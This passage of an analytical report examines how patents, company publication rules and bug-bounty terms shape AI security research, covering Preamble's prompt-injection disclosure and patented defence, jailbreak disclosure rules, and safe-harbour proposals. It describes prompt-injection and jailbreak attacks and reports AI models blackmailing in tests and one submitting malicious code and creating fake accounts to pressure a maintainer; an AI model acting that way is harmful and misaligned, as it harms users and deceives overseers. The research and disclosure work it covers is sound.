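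A security researcher who only publishes a paper doesn't need the promise, because describing an attack does not infringe a patent. The promise would matter more to someone who builds a copy of a patented OpenAI system, such as the customised chatbot platform with its automatic policy check, to show how it fails. The exception could then matter, because OpenAI might well say that publishing a working attack on ChatGPT harms its users.

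PatentVest found no patent lawsuits started by OpenAI and no programme for selling licences. It concluded that OpenAI's portfolio looks defensive, but warned that this could change if the company goes public and shareholders expect it to earn money from everything it owns.

### Preamble and the discovery of prompt injection

Preamble, a Pittsburgh start-up that sells software for controlling language models, found an important attack and patented a defence against it. In early May 2022 its staff discovered that a user's text could override the instructions a developer had given GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. They called this command injection, but it is now known as prompt injection, a name the programmer Simon Willison later gave it.

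The dates below come mainly from two documents. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records the company's messages to OpenAI. *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input* (Cefalu, McHugh and Heichman, 2026), the second of Preamble's two patents, lists the earlier applications it relies on.

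| Date | Event | Days since the report to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2022 | Preamble privately reports the attack to OpenAI, which confirms receipt 30 minutes later | 0 |
| 4 May 2022 | Preamble sends OpenAI more examples and files its first provisional application | 1 |
| 12 May 2022 | Preamble files a second provisional application | 9 |
| Early September 2022 | Preamble's researchers post a preprint | About 125 |
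| 12 September 2022 | Willison writes about the attack, which Riley Goodside has just made public | 132 |
| 22 September 2022 | Preamble publishes its account of the report to OpenAI | 142 |
| 4 May 2023 | Preamble files a full application | 366 |
| 15 October 2024 | The patent office grants the first patent | 896 |
| 28 April 2026 | The patent office grants the second patent | 1,456 |

Preamble told OpenAI about the attack the day before it filed its first patent application, so the patent did not delay the warning. Reporting first may have put a European patent at risk, but the American grace period protected Preamble in the United States. Preamble filed a second application under the same title eight days after the first, perhaps to add detail.

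It is less clear who first made the attack public. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a guide from the security firm NCC Group (Selvi, 2022), credits Goodside, who demonstrated the attack on Twitter in September. But Preamble asks people citing its research to cite a preprint from the same month. The preprint's low number in its repository suggests that it appeared in the first week, several days before Goodside's post. If so, Preamble disclosed the attack first, although Goodside's post attracted far more attention. Either way, the public learned of the attack a little over four months after OpenAI did.

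The defence may have stayed private for longer than the attack. Preamble's account of 22 September probably outlined at least part of the defence, because the web address Selvi links to for it includes the words "how we can begin to solve it". If it did not, readers would have had to wait until the patent office published the application, in about November 2023 under the 18-month rule.

### What the 2026 patent covers

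The patent covers a way to stop the attack rather than the attack itself. The idea comes from an older computer security technique, in which processors mark some regions of memory as data and will not run anything stored there as a program. This prevents an attacker from running code disguised as data. Cefalu, McHugh and Heichman propose something similar for language models, which receive a developer's instructions and a user's text as one stream of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

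The broadest claim describes a system that works in four steps:

1. It receives a sequence of tokens and determines which instructions are trusted and which are not.
2. It attaches a tag to each instruction that shows whether it came from a trusted source, and represents trusted and untrusted instructions with different sets of tokens.
3. It changes the input to show that the model should obey the trusted instructions and disregard the others, and it removes the untrusted instructions.
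4. The model carries out the trusted instructions.

The narrower claims add optional features. In one, the two sets of tokens have separate, incompatible dictionaries, so a user cannot type a trusted token. In another, training penalises the model whenever it follows an instruction that came even partly from an untrusted source. In a third, the system reports users to management if they enter untrusted instructions.

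A system normally infringes a patent claim only if it includes every element. A filter that rejects a suspicious message outright, without tagging tokens by source, would lack several elements. A model that learns to ignore commands in a web page but still receives the whole page would not remove the untrusted instructions. Courts sometimes extend a claim to close equivalents, but many common defences appear to fall outside this patent.

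Even so, the patent concerns an important approach. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that engineers fixed similar attacks on databases by strictly separating data from instructions. A language model makes no such distinction internally, since it only predicts the next token. If someone finds a reliable way to build that separation into a model, Preamble could argue that its patents cover it. The patent's description contains no measurements of how well the method works, so the patent may cover an idea that other people will have to make practical.

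Other researchers have continued to publish in this area. In July 2025, nine months after the first patent, *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described another defence that relies on special tokens. The researchers worked at the University of California, Berkeley, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose lawyers could easily have learned of Preamble's patent. The paper shows that researchers at two companies with a commercial interest in such defences felt free to publish, though the patent may have deterred others.

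### Did the patent or the danger keep Preamble quiet?

Preamble's chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, writes in *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* (2026) that the company decided not to share its methods because the attack was "so simple and devastatingly effective". He wrote this almost four years later on the company's website, and Preamble advertises its part in the discovery, so the dates are better evidence than his explanation.

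The dates mostly support McHugh. After Preamble filed its second provisional application on 12 May, it could have published everything in the two applications without losing any patent rights it still had. The need to file first can therefore explain at most nine days of the four months, or only one day if the first application already described the defence well.

Patenting could also have encouraged silence less directly. Preamble had until May 2023 to develop the idea and file a full application. If the attack became public in the meantime, competitors might publish improvements before Preamble could claim them. But Preamble revealed the attack in September 2022, almost eight months before it filed the full application. A company mainly worried about competitors' improvements would have waited longer, although secrecy would have protected little after Goodside's post.

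The danger does not fully explain the delay either. In the same article, McHugh says that prompt injection posed no critical threat to customers in 2022, because models had no access to company databases and could not control a computer. At worst, an attacker could make a model write offensive text or misclassify something. McHugh may have been worried about future systems, which did become far more vulnerable, but that worry was as strong a reason for secrecy in September as in May. OpenAI had not fixed the flaw by September either. Selvi wrote in December that prompt injection still had no equivalent of the standard solution for databases.

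Coordinated disclosure fits the timing better than either explanation on its own. Security researchers often give a company about three months to fix its software before they publish, and Preamble gave OpenAI four. No agreed deadline appears in Preamble's published record, so Preamble may also have spent the summer testing other models and writing up the results for the preprint.

Preamble also had commercial reasons to publish. It was a little-known company selling protection against misuse of AI, and a famous discovery would have been good advertising. Because it stayed quiet, Goodside received most of the credit for revealing the attack, and Willison named it. In its September account, Preamble says it wants to establish "an accurate historical record", and it still says its staff discovered prompt injection.

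Patenting probably delayed this finding by no more than nine days, and perhaps not at all. The other four months of delay did some harm, because developers building products on GPT-3 did not know about the flaw and outside researchers could not work on it. People began to propose defences soon after the attack became public. By early December, Selvi described six, including a preliminary test of each input that another developer had suggested in October. Publication also did some harm, because Twitter users hijacked an automated account that replied to posts about remote work, although Selvi says people exploited the flaw mostly for fun.

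The Preamble case alone cannot show how often patents delay AI security findings. It is well documented because the company wanted credit for its discovery. A company that found an attack, patented a defence and never mentioned the attack would leave only a patent application, which might not show when it found the attack.

### Licences and lawsuits

Preamble wants to earn money from its patents. Preamble (2024) announced that the first patent gave it the exclusive right to use the method or license it to others. Its web page *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Consulting* offers licences with help from the inventors and promises customers "protection competitors can’t match". To keep that promise, Preamble has to stop competitors from using the method without a licence, so it has a reason to enforce the patent if the patent proves valuable.

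As of early December 2026, neither Preamble nor anyone else appears to have sued or publicly demanded payment over an AI safety patent. The patent suits against the large AI companies concern other technology. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Many Worlds 2T Innovations accused OpenAI of infringing five patents. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reports that a Texas company sued Anthropic in November over patents on attention, a technique for weighting parts of a model's input by their relevance.

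One lawsuit does involve prompt injection, but the plaintiff relies on trade secrets rather than patents. In June 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued Doximity, alleging that Doximity had used prompt injection to extract confidential information from its system. The law firm Kilpatrick describes the case as an early example of how companies may litigate such claims. Doximity was a competitor, but a security researcher who makes a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions uses a similar technique and could face a similar accusation.

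Even without patent lawsuits, some companies may have had to pay or change a product. Patent owners usually begin with a private letter, and a company that agrees to buy a licence has little reason to announce it. HID Global's letter to IOActive became public only because it disrupted a conference talk.

The risk for companies may grow as patent offices grant more patents on defences. Selvi recommends using as many protections as possible at once, because an attacker may get past any single one. A company following this advice could combine an input filter, a separate check on the model's answers and a system for tagging trusted text, and a different patent owner might have a claim on each. Heller and Eisenberg feared this kind of divided ownership in biology, and as in biology, it would probably trouble companies selling products more than academic researchers.

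## Do AI companies hold back safety research for commercial reasons?

OpenAI and Anthropic patent very little, so their main way to keep a safety result from competitors is not to publish it. Researchers at large AI companies usually need approval to publish, and the companies do not announce which papers they turn down. Outsiders learn about these decisions from current and former employees, many of them anonymous, and from the papers the companies do publish.

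### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, writes that the company wanted to prevent competitors from benefiting from its research. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher who could not imagine DeepMind today releasing the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

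Six months is a long publication delay in AI safety research, because a company may replace a language model before a finding about how to attack it is published. The American surveys of life scientists counted only delays longer than six months, but biological results rarely go out of date that quickly.

The embargo applies to papers that might help competitors. The scientists also described a reluctance to publish results that would embarrass Google, and this reluctance matters more than the embargo for AI security findings. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind did not let researchers publish comparisons that made Gemini, its main family of models, look bad. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

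That work reportedly included a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, which DeepMind blocked because publishing it might have seemed "hostile". If the account is right, DeepMind withheld an AI security finding for a reason unrelated to danger. But a person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company does not block papers on security vulnerabilities, and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The newspaper did not name the paper, so outsiders cannot check whether it was later published.

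DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed. It told the newspaper that it remained committed to publishing and wanted its teams to remain able to contribute to the wider field. According to a summary by the blogger Berkowitz, the company also argued that the new process spares researchers wasted effort by telling them early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

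DeepMind accepts that it changed the rules, so the dispute is mainly about their purpose and effects. Seven scientists are a small part of its staff, and frustrated researchers have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a journalist. None of the accounts gives the number of papers that DeepMind delayed or blocked, or the share that concerned safety.

Google was also late with a safety report in spring 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reports that on 2 April 2025 a spokesperson called the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "forthcoming", although Google had already released the model. A week later the report was still missing. The spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release, so it had results that it had not shared with users. Google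 may have delayed the report for commercial reasons, or it may not have finished writing it.

Contracts may discourage DeepMind's staff from revealing that the company has refused a paper, so the public record may understate how often this happens. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report on a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, which many employees in London had signed as a condition of employment. Dozens of them joined a discussion of the clause, and one told the newspaper that it was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires.

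### Testimony about OpenAI and Anthropic

Several former OpenAI employees have said that publishing there became harder. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and of the growing influence of the company's communications staff. Miles Brundage, who led its policy research, left that October and said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished.

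French-Owen's statement is the most relevant to technical safety research, but it does not establish why the work was unpublished. Kokotajlo and Brundage worked on policy and governance, where a paper can conflict with a company's lobbying. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on controlling future AI systems until the company disbanded it in 2024. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said anonymously that the team had mostly been free to publish.

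The most detailed complaints about OpenAI concern its economic research. In December 2025, WIRED cited four anonymous sources who said the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The report, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, linked this reluctance to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

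After one of those departures, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Earlier that year, a former OpenAI policy researcher had said anonymously that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A rule against publishing problems without solutions would especially restrict security research, because researchers can find an attack in a day but take years to find a reliable defence, though nobody has reported that OpenAI applies such a rule to that field.

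Testimony about Anthropic is more favourable, though there is less of it. One of its researchers said privately in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were generally free to publish and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. Both were senior employees when they spoke, so they had reasons to describe their employer kindly.

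OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited trade secrets when negotiating with outsiders who test their models. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish. Another source said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what people need to know to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Anthropic replied that its past evaluators decide for themselves what to publish, while OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports (Stan, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, 2026). If the companies worry about trade secrets in outsiders' reports, they are probably at least as cautious with their own.

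### What companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined what companies do publish. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

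By this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. DeepMind also published a noticeable amount on privacy and security, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to its interest in selling secure cloud services.

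Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that appear once people use a model. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table gives the counts for each topic and its share of all 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers after credit is divided.

| Topic | Company papers | Share of company papers | University papers | Share of university papers |
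|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
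| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect these topics partly because the findings could hurt sales or attract regulation. They also blame a belief among researchers that far-off catastrophes matter more than present harms. The figures offer only limited support for the commercial explanation. Hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact, are an embarrassing and well-known flaw in the companies' products, yet companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did. Companies and universities devoted similar shares to flattery, persuasion, audits and copyright, although the numbers are tiny.

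Companies trailed universities mainly in research on medicine, finance and misinformation. Universities have medical schools, business schools and social scientists, so they would probably publish more on these subjects even if companies withheld nothing. Companies may favor research on accuracy because it also makes their products more useful. Commercial interests could therefore influence which topics companies study without leading them to suppress any results.

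An earlier, narrower count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), covered technical work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. It found 80 such papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about training models with better human feedback, 19 about mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings), 10 about robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 about tests for dangerous capabilities. One used deliberately created examples of deceptive or otherwise misbehaving models, and none was about controlling a model that its developer does not trust.

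Human feedback had the most papers of any topic, even though companies might seem to have the most to lose by publishing this work, since the same methods make chatbots more helpful. The companies may not have minded sharing it, or they may have done so much of it that publishing even a small fraction produced more papers than any other topic.

### Why counts of papers cannot show what companies withheld

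Calculating the share of safety research that a company withholds requires knowing how many studies it finished as well as how many it published. Suppose one company finishes 100 safety studies and publishes 40, while another finishes 20 and publishes all of them. Judged by publications alone, the first company appears twice as productive, even though it withheld 60 studies. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they also considered which kinds of research each company had reasons to pursue, whether or not it published them.

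Changes over time are hard to interpret too. Strauss and colleagues found signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, especially at DeepMind. They suggest DeepMind may have been publishing less for competitive reasons, as the Financial Times later reported, but also mention its shift from pure research to developing Gemini. Researchers who move to product work write fewer papers even if nobody stops them from publishing. The general fall may also be partly due to the databases, which can take time to add recent papers.

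An embargo can temporarily reduce the number of papers a laboratory publishes, even if every paper eventually appears. If a laboratory finishes ten papers a month and, from 1 January, holds each new one for six months, it publishes nothing until July and 60 papers that year instead of 120. The next year it publishes 120 again, so the count recovers fully even though every paper is still six months late.

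Counting papers also doesn't show what companies leave out of them. A company can publish a defence but omit the tests that the defence failed, or describe an attack without naming the product it worked on. To detect such omissions, an outsider would need a list of the studies the company had started and the measurements it had planned, which AI companies do not publish.

### Reasons to publish, and findings that hurt the publisher

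Safety research can also be good for business. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to attract customers and skilled employees. Publications have made the companies influential in this field. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had each published only about 60 papers of any kind.

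Strict publication rules can drive researchers away. One anonymous scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that the restrictions led some people to leave DeepMind. Nolan cites an analysis by the data company Zeki of hiring for research and advanced engineering across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. DeepMind accounted for 49% of this hiring in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

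The rules are unlikely to be the main reason researchers left DeepMind. Rival companies also offered more cash and shares that could become very valuable when the companies went public. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three had published far fewer papers than DeepMind in Strauss and colleagues' data, though this omits papers published only on Meta's website.

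DeepMind continued to publish safety research after it tightened its rules. In the week of the Financial Times report, it released a 145-page paper on how it plans to make advanced AI safe (Fortune, 2025). The following month it published a paper on prompt injections hidden in emails and documents that its Gemini 2.5 models read. Florian (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind reveals new strategy to defend Gemini 2.5 AI* that the paper set out the company's security measures against these attacks. Publishing a weakness with a defence is less embarrassing than publishing the weakness alone, but the paper still disclosed the weakness to customers.

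Anthropic has published more damaging findings. In 2025 it reported that its Claude models had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, and many news articles then portrayed Claude as sinister. In July 2026 it disclosed breaches involving its own AI and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems. A competitor that saw this coverage might decide it was safer not to disclose similar results.

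In October 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, about a July test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During the test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The statement was frank, but Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret, because the institute already knew about it and published its own investigation that month. The case is therefore better evidence that outside testing leads to disclosure than that Anthropic would have disclosed the incident on its own. Outside testing depends on access, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest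 model to the institute.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) is weaker evidence that the company publishes research against its own interests, because Anthropic had commercial reasons to publish this finding and little reason to withhold it. The paper describes an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. A Claude model found the attack while working with one researcher, and HAWK's designers withdrew their proposal the next day. The discovery advertised Claude's abilities, and the weakness was in someone else's design. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication put no users at risk.

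### Commercial motives and other reasons for silence

A company worried about hazardous information would withhold working attacks and publish most other results. DeepMind is reportedly reluctant to publish comparisons in which Gemini does worse than a rival, but danger cannot explain this, because such comparisons don't help attackers. Danger is also a poor explanation for a standard six-month embargo, because how long a security finding remains dangerous depends on how long the flaw takes to fix. Six months makes more sense as a head start over competitors.

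When a company withholds a paper that describes how to get past its safeguards, danger is a better explanation than commercial interest. Delaney and colleagues note that some robustness research is safer unpublished because it would help attackers, while interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish. But a company can describe almost any embarrassing flaw as hazardous, and outsiders who have not read the paper cannot judge whether the company is right.

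Much of the unpublished safety work was probably never written up because papers take effort to write and many results are small improvements or failed experiments. Commercial motives can still play a part, because companies decide how their researchers spend their time. ITdaily reports that DeepMind gives teams working on commercial Gemini products more resources than research teams.

Of the reasons for withholding safety research, overlap with capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful or useful, is the hardest to separate from commercial interest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and then made chatbots much more useful. A company with a new method like this may want to keep it from competitors, or may fear that publishing it would speed up the development of dangerous systems. What the company does with the method offers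 some evidence of its motive. If it uses the method in its own products and shares it with nobody, it gains a commercial advantage from secrecy, whatever its other concerns. Commercial advantage is an unlikely motive if the company privately shares the method with competitors' safety teams.

On this evidence, DeepMind has very probably delayed or blocked some research for commercial reasons, and some of it probably concerned safety. The case against OpenAI is strong for economic and policy research but weaker for technical safety work, where former employees give differing accounts of how freely researchers could publish. The evidence about Anthropic suggests a more open policy with exceptions, though it relies heavily on the company's own staff. The share of safety findings that each company withholds for commercial reasons is unknown.

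### Crash data at self-driving car companies

Makers of self-driving cars, like AI companies, learn about safety from failures that outsiders cannot see. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve employees of self-driving car companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. These companies rarely share such records, though other companies could use them to make their own cars safer.

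The interviews revealed two obstacles to sharing that earlier research had missed. First, crash data are expensive to collect and prepare, and they contain much of what a company has learned about making its cars safe, so sharing them can cause conflict even within a company. Second, the employees regarded safety knowledge as private and a source of competitive advantage, rather than as a public good. The study had only twelve interviewees, so it cannot establish how common this view is, but it does show that a company can be secretive about safety because it values safety highly.

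AI companies log successful attacks on their models and harmful answers that the models gave to real users. Strauss and colleagues argue that outside researchers need these data to measure harm, but that companies keep them private because of competition and the risk of lawsuits. The logs would be valuable to a competitor building a filter against prompt injection, just as the record of a difficult near-crash would be valuable to another car maker.

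The comparison works less well for catastrophic risks. A passenger directly benefits from choosing the safer car, and a self-driving car company needs to convince regulators that its cars are safe before it can sell rides. A business that buys an AI model also benefits directly if the model resists attacks and does not leak the business's data. But if an AI system causes a worldwide disaster, the business bears only a tiny part of the harm, whichever supplier it chose. Customers therefore have little reason to pay one supplier more for reducing that risk. If AI companies behave like the car companies, they are likely to guard their data on everyday attacks and defences most closely, and to be more willing to share research on catastrophic risks unless it also improves their products.

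## How do companies' terms limit what outside researchers can report?

Outside researchers can find weaknesses in a company's AI models by attacking them through the public product, without seeing the company's private logs. They usually need an account, which requires accepting the company's terms. If the company objects to their research, it can close the account, which is much easier than seeking an injunction as Volkswagen did.

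### Terms of service and account suspensions

An AI company's terms of service usually include a usage policy that lists what customers may not ask its models to do, but testers often have to ask for those things. For example, to learn whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, a tester has to try to get the explanation, usually with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the model's safeguards.

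*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms of at least six of them prohibited many of the tests that researchers use to find flaws, and the companies did not say clearly when research was exempt. Longpre and colleagues knew of testers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. They found an appeals process at only three of the seven. Some terms also protected commercial interests directly. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, ended if a user relied on the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit.

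OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so it stopped less research than its written terms suggest, but testers could not count on this leniency. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who shared findings only with close contacts, delayed the most sensitive ones or chose less sensitive topics from the start. These discussions left out anyone whom the terms had deterred from testing. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, cited a published study in which Deng, Liu and colleagues, who had built a tool for automated jailbreaks, kept one experiment small because of "the rate limit and account suspension risks".

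Researchers can avoid suspension by testing models on their own computers, but the most widely used products are mostly unavailable that way. They can also apply for approved access, which sometimes comes with free credits, or work for the company as paid testers. OpenAI selects members of its testing network by application and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Longpre and colleagues report that access programmes often did not notify applicants of rejections, and that researchers believed it helped to know someone at OpenAI. Researchers who need a company's approval for future projects also have a reason not to embarrass it.

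### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises to testers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would restore any that it suspended by mistake. In return, testers would avoid harming users and follow coordinated disclosure, usually with a 90-day wait before publication. The company could not be the only judge of whether a tester had acted in good faith.

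Under Longpre and colleagues' proposal, the protection would depend on what a person did, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it, including criminals posing as researchers. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious account before it knows what the user will do with the results. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could offer an independently reviewed appeal.

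Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of the seven companies it examined offered outside researchers comprehensive protection, although more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for it. Several companies had safe harbours for ordinary security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the safe harbour proposal.

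### Copyright and hacking law in the United States

Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A model's software may be copyrighted, so testers worried that getting around its safeguards could break this law. The government considers exemptions every three years. In 2024 it renewed one for good-faith security research, and nobody opposed the renewal (Federal Register, 2024). But testers feared that this exemption would not cover research on bias and other harmful outputs that are not security flaws, and they supported a petition for a new exemption.

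The US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) called the research socially important but recommended refusing the petition for an exemption. The office concluded that section 1201 did not appear to apply to the conduct testers had described. Companies restricted the testers through control of their own platforms, using accounts, usage limits and contract terms. An exemption from copyright law would not have stopped a company from closing a tester's account. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted the recommendation.

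The refusal partly helps testers because it suggests that section 1201 would be a weak basis for suing someone who jailbreaks a chatbot running on a company's servers. A court could still disagree, and the office did not change companies' contracts. The office suggested that Congress might act and invited testers to try again in the next round if they had better evidence.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI has already made a similar claim, alleging that the New York Times's tests of its model amounted to hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department said that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for other firms, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy also does not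 prevent private lawsuits.

### What testers could publish in 2026

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic says in the terms of its main bug bounty, dated 7 May 2026, that it fully supports researchers' right to publish. But researchers may not reveal even that a flaw exists "until you have received written confirmation from us", and the terms set no deadline for that confirmation. Anthropic also promises not to sue testers who, in its "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow the rules.

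The terms are stricter for jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, in this case a single prompt that made the model answer all five of the programme's questions about biological dangers. Under its terms, all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme for newer models, doubled the reward and kept the NDA.

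Anthropic's equivalent programme covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It bans disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent", as quoted in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. Both have been frustrated when reporting jailbreaks to companies, so they are not neutral, but they quote the terms directly.

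| Programme | What it covers | What testers may publish, and when | Whether testers may tell other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's main bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | The flaw, once Anthropic confirms in writing | Yes, about similar flaws in those developers' products |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Claude Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks | Their findings, once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic | Yes |
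| Anthropic's weapons jailbreak bounty | Jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Nothing without Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks related to biological risks | Nothing without OpenAI's express consent | Unclear |

Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The US government reportedly got access to Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch because of its cyber capabilities, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled jailbreak reports well. The type of danger may also matter, since defenders can repair software after an attack becomes public but cannot withdraw published instructions for a weapon.

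The public programmes often exclude jailbreaks. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as prompt injections that reliably hijack a user's AI agent, but it excluded jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them too. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Anthropic provides an email address for reporting jailbreaks but excludes them from its main bug bounty, so it is unclear whether its promise not to sue covers people who report them.

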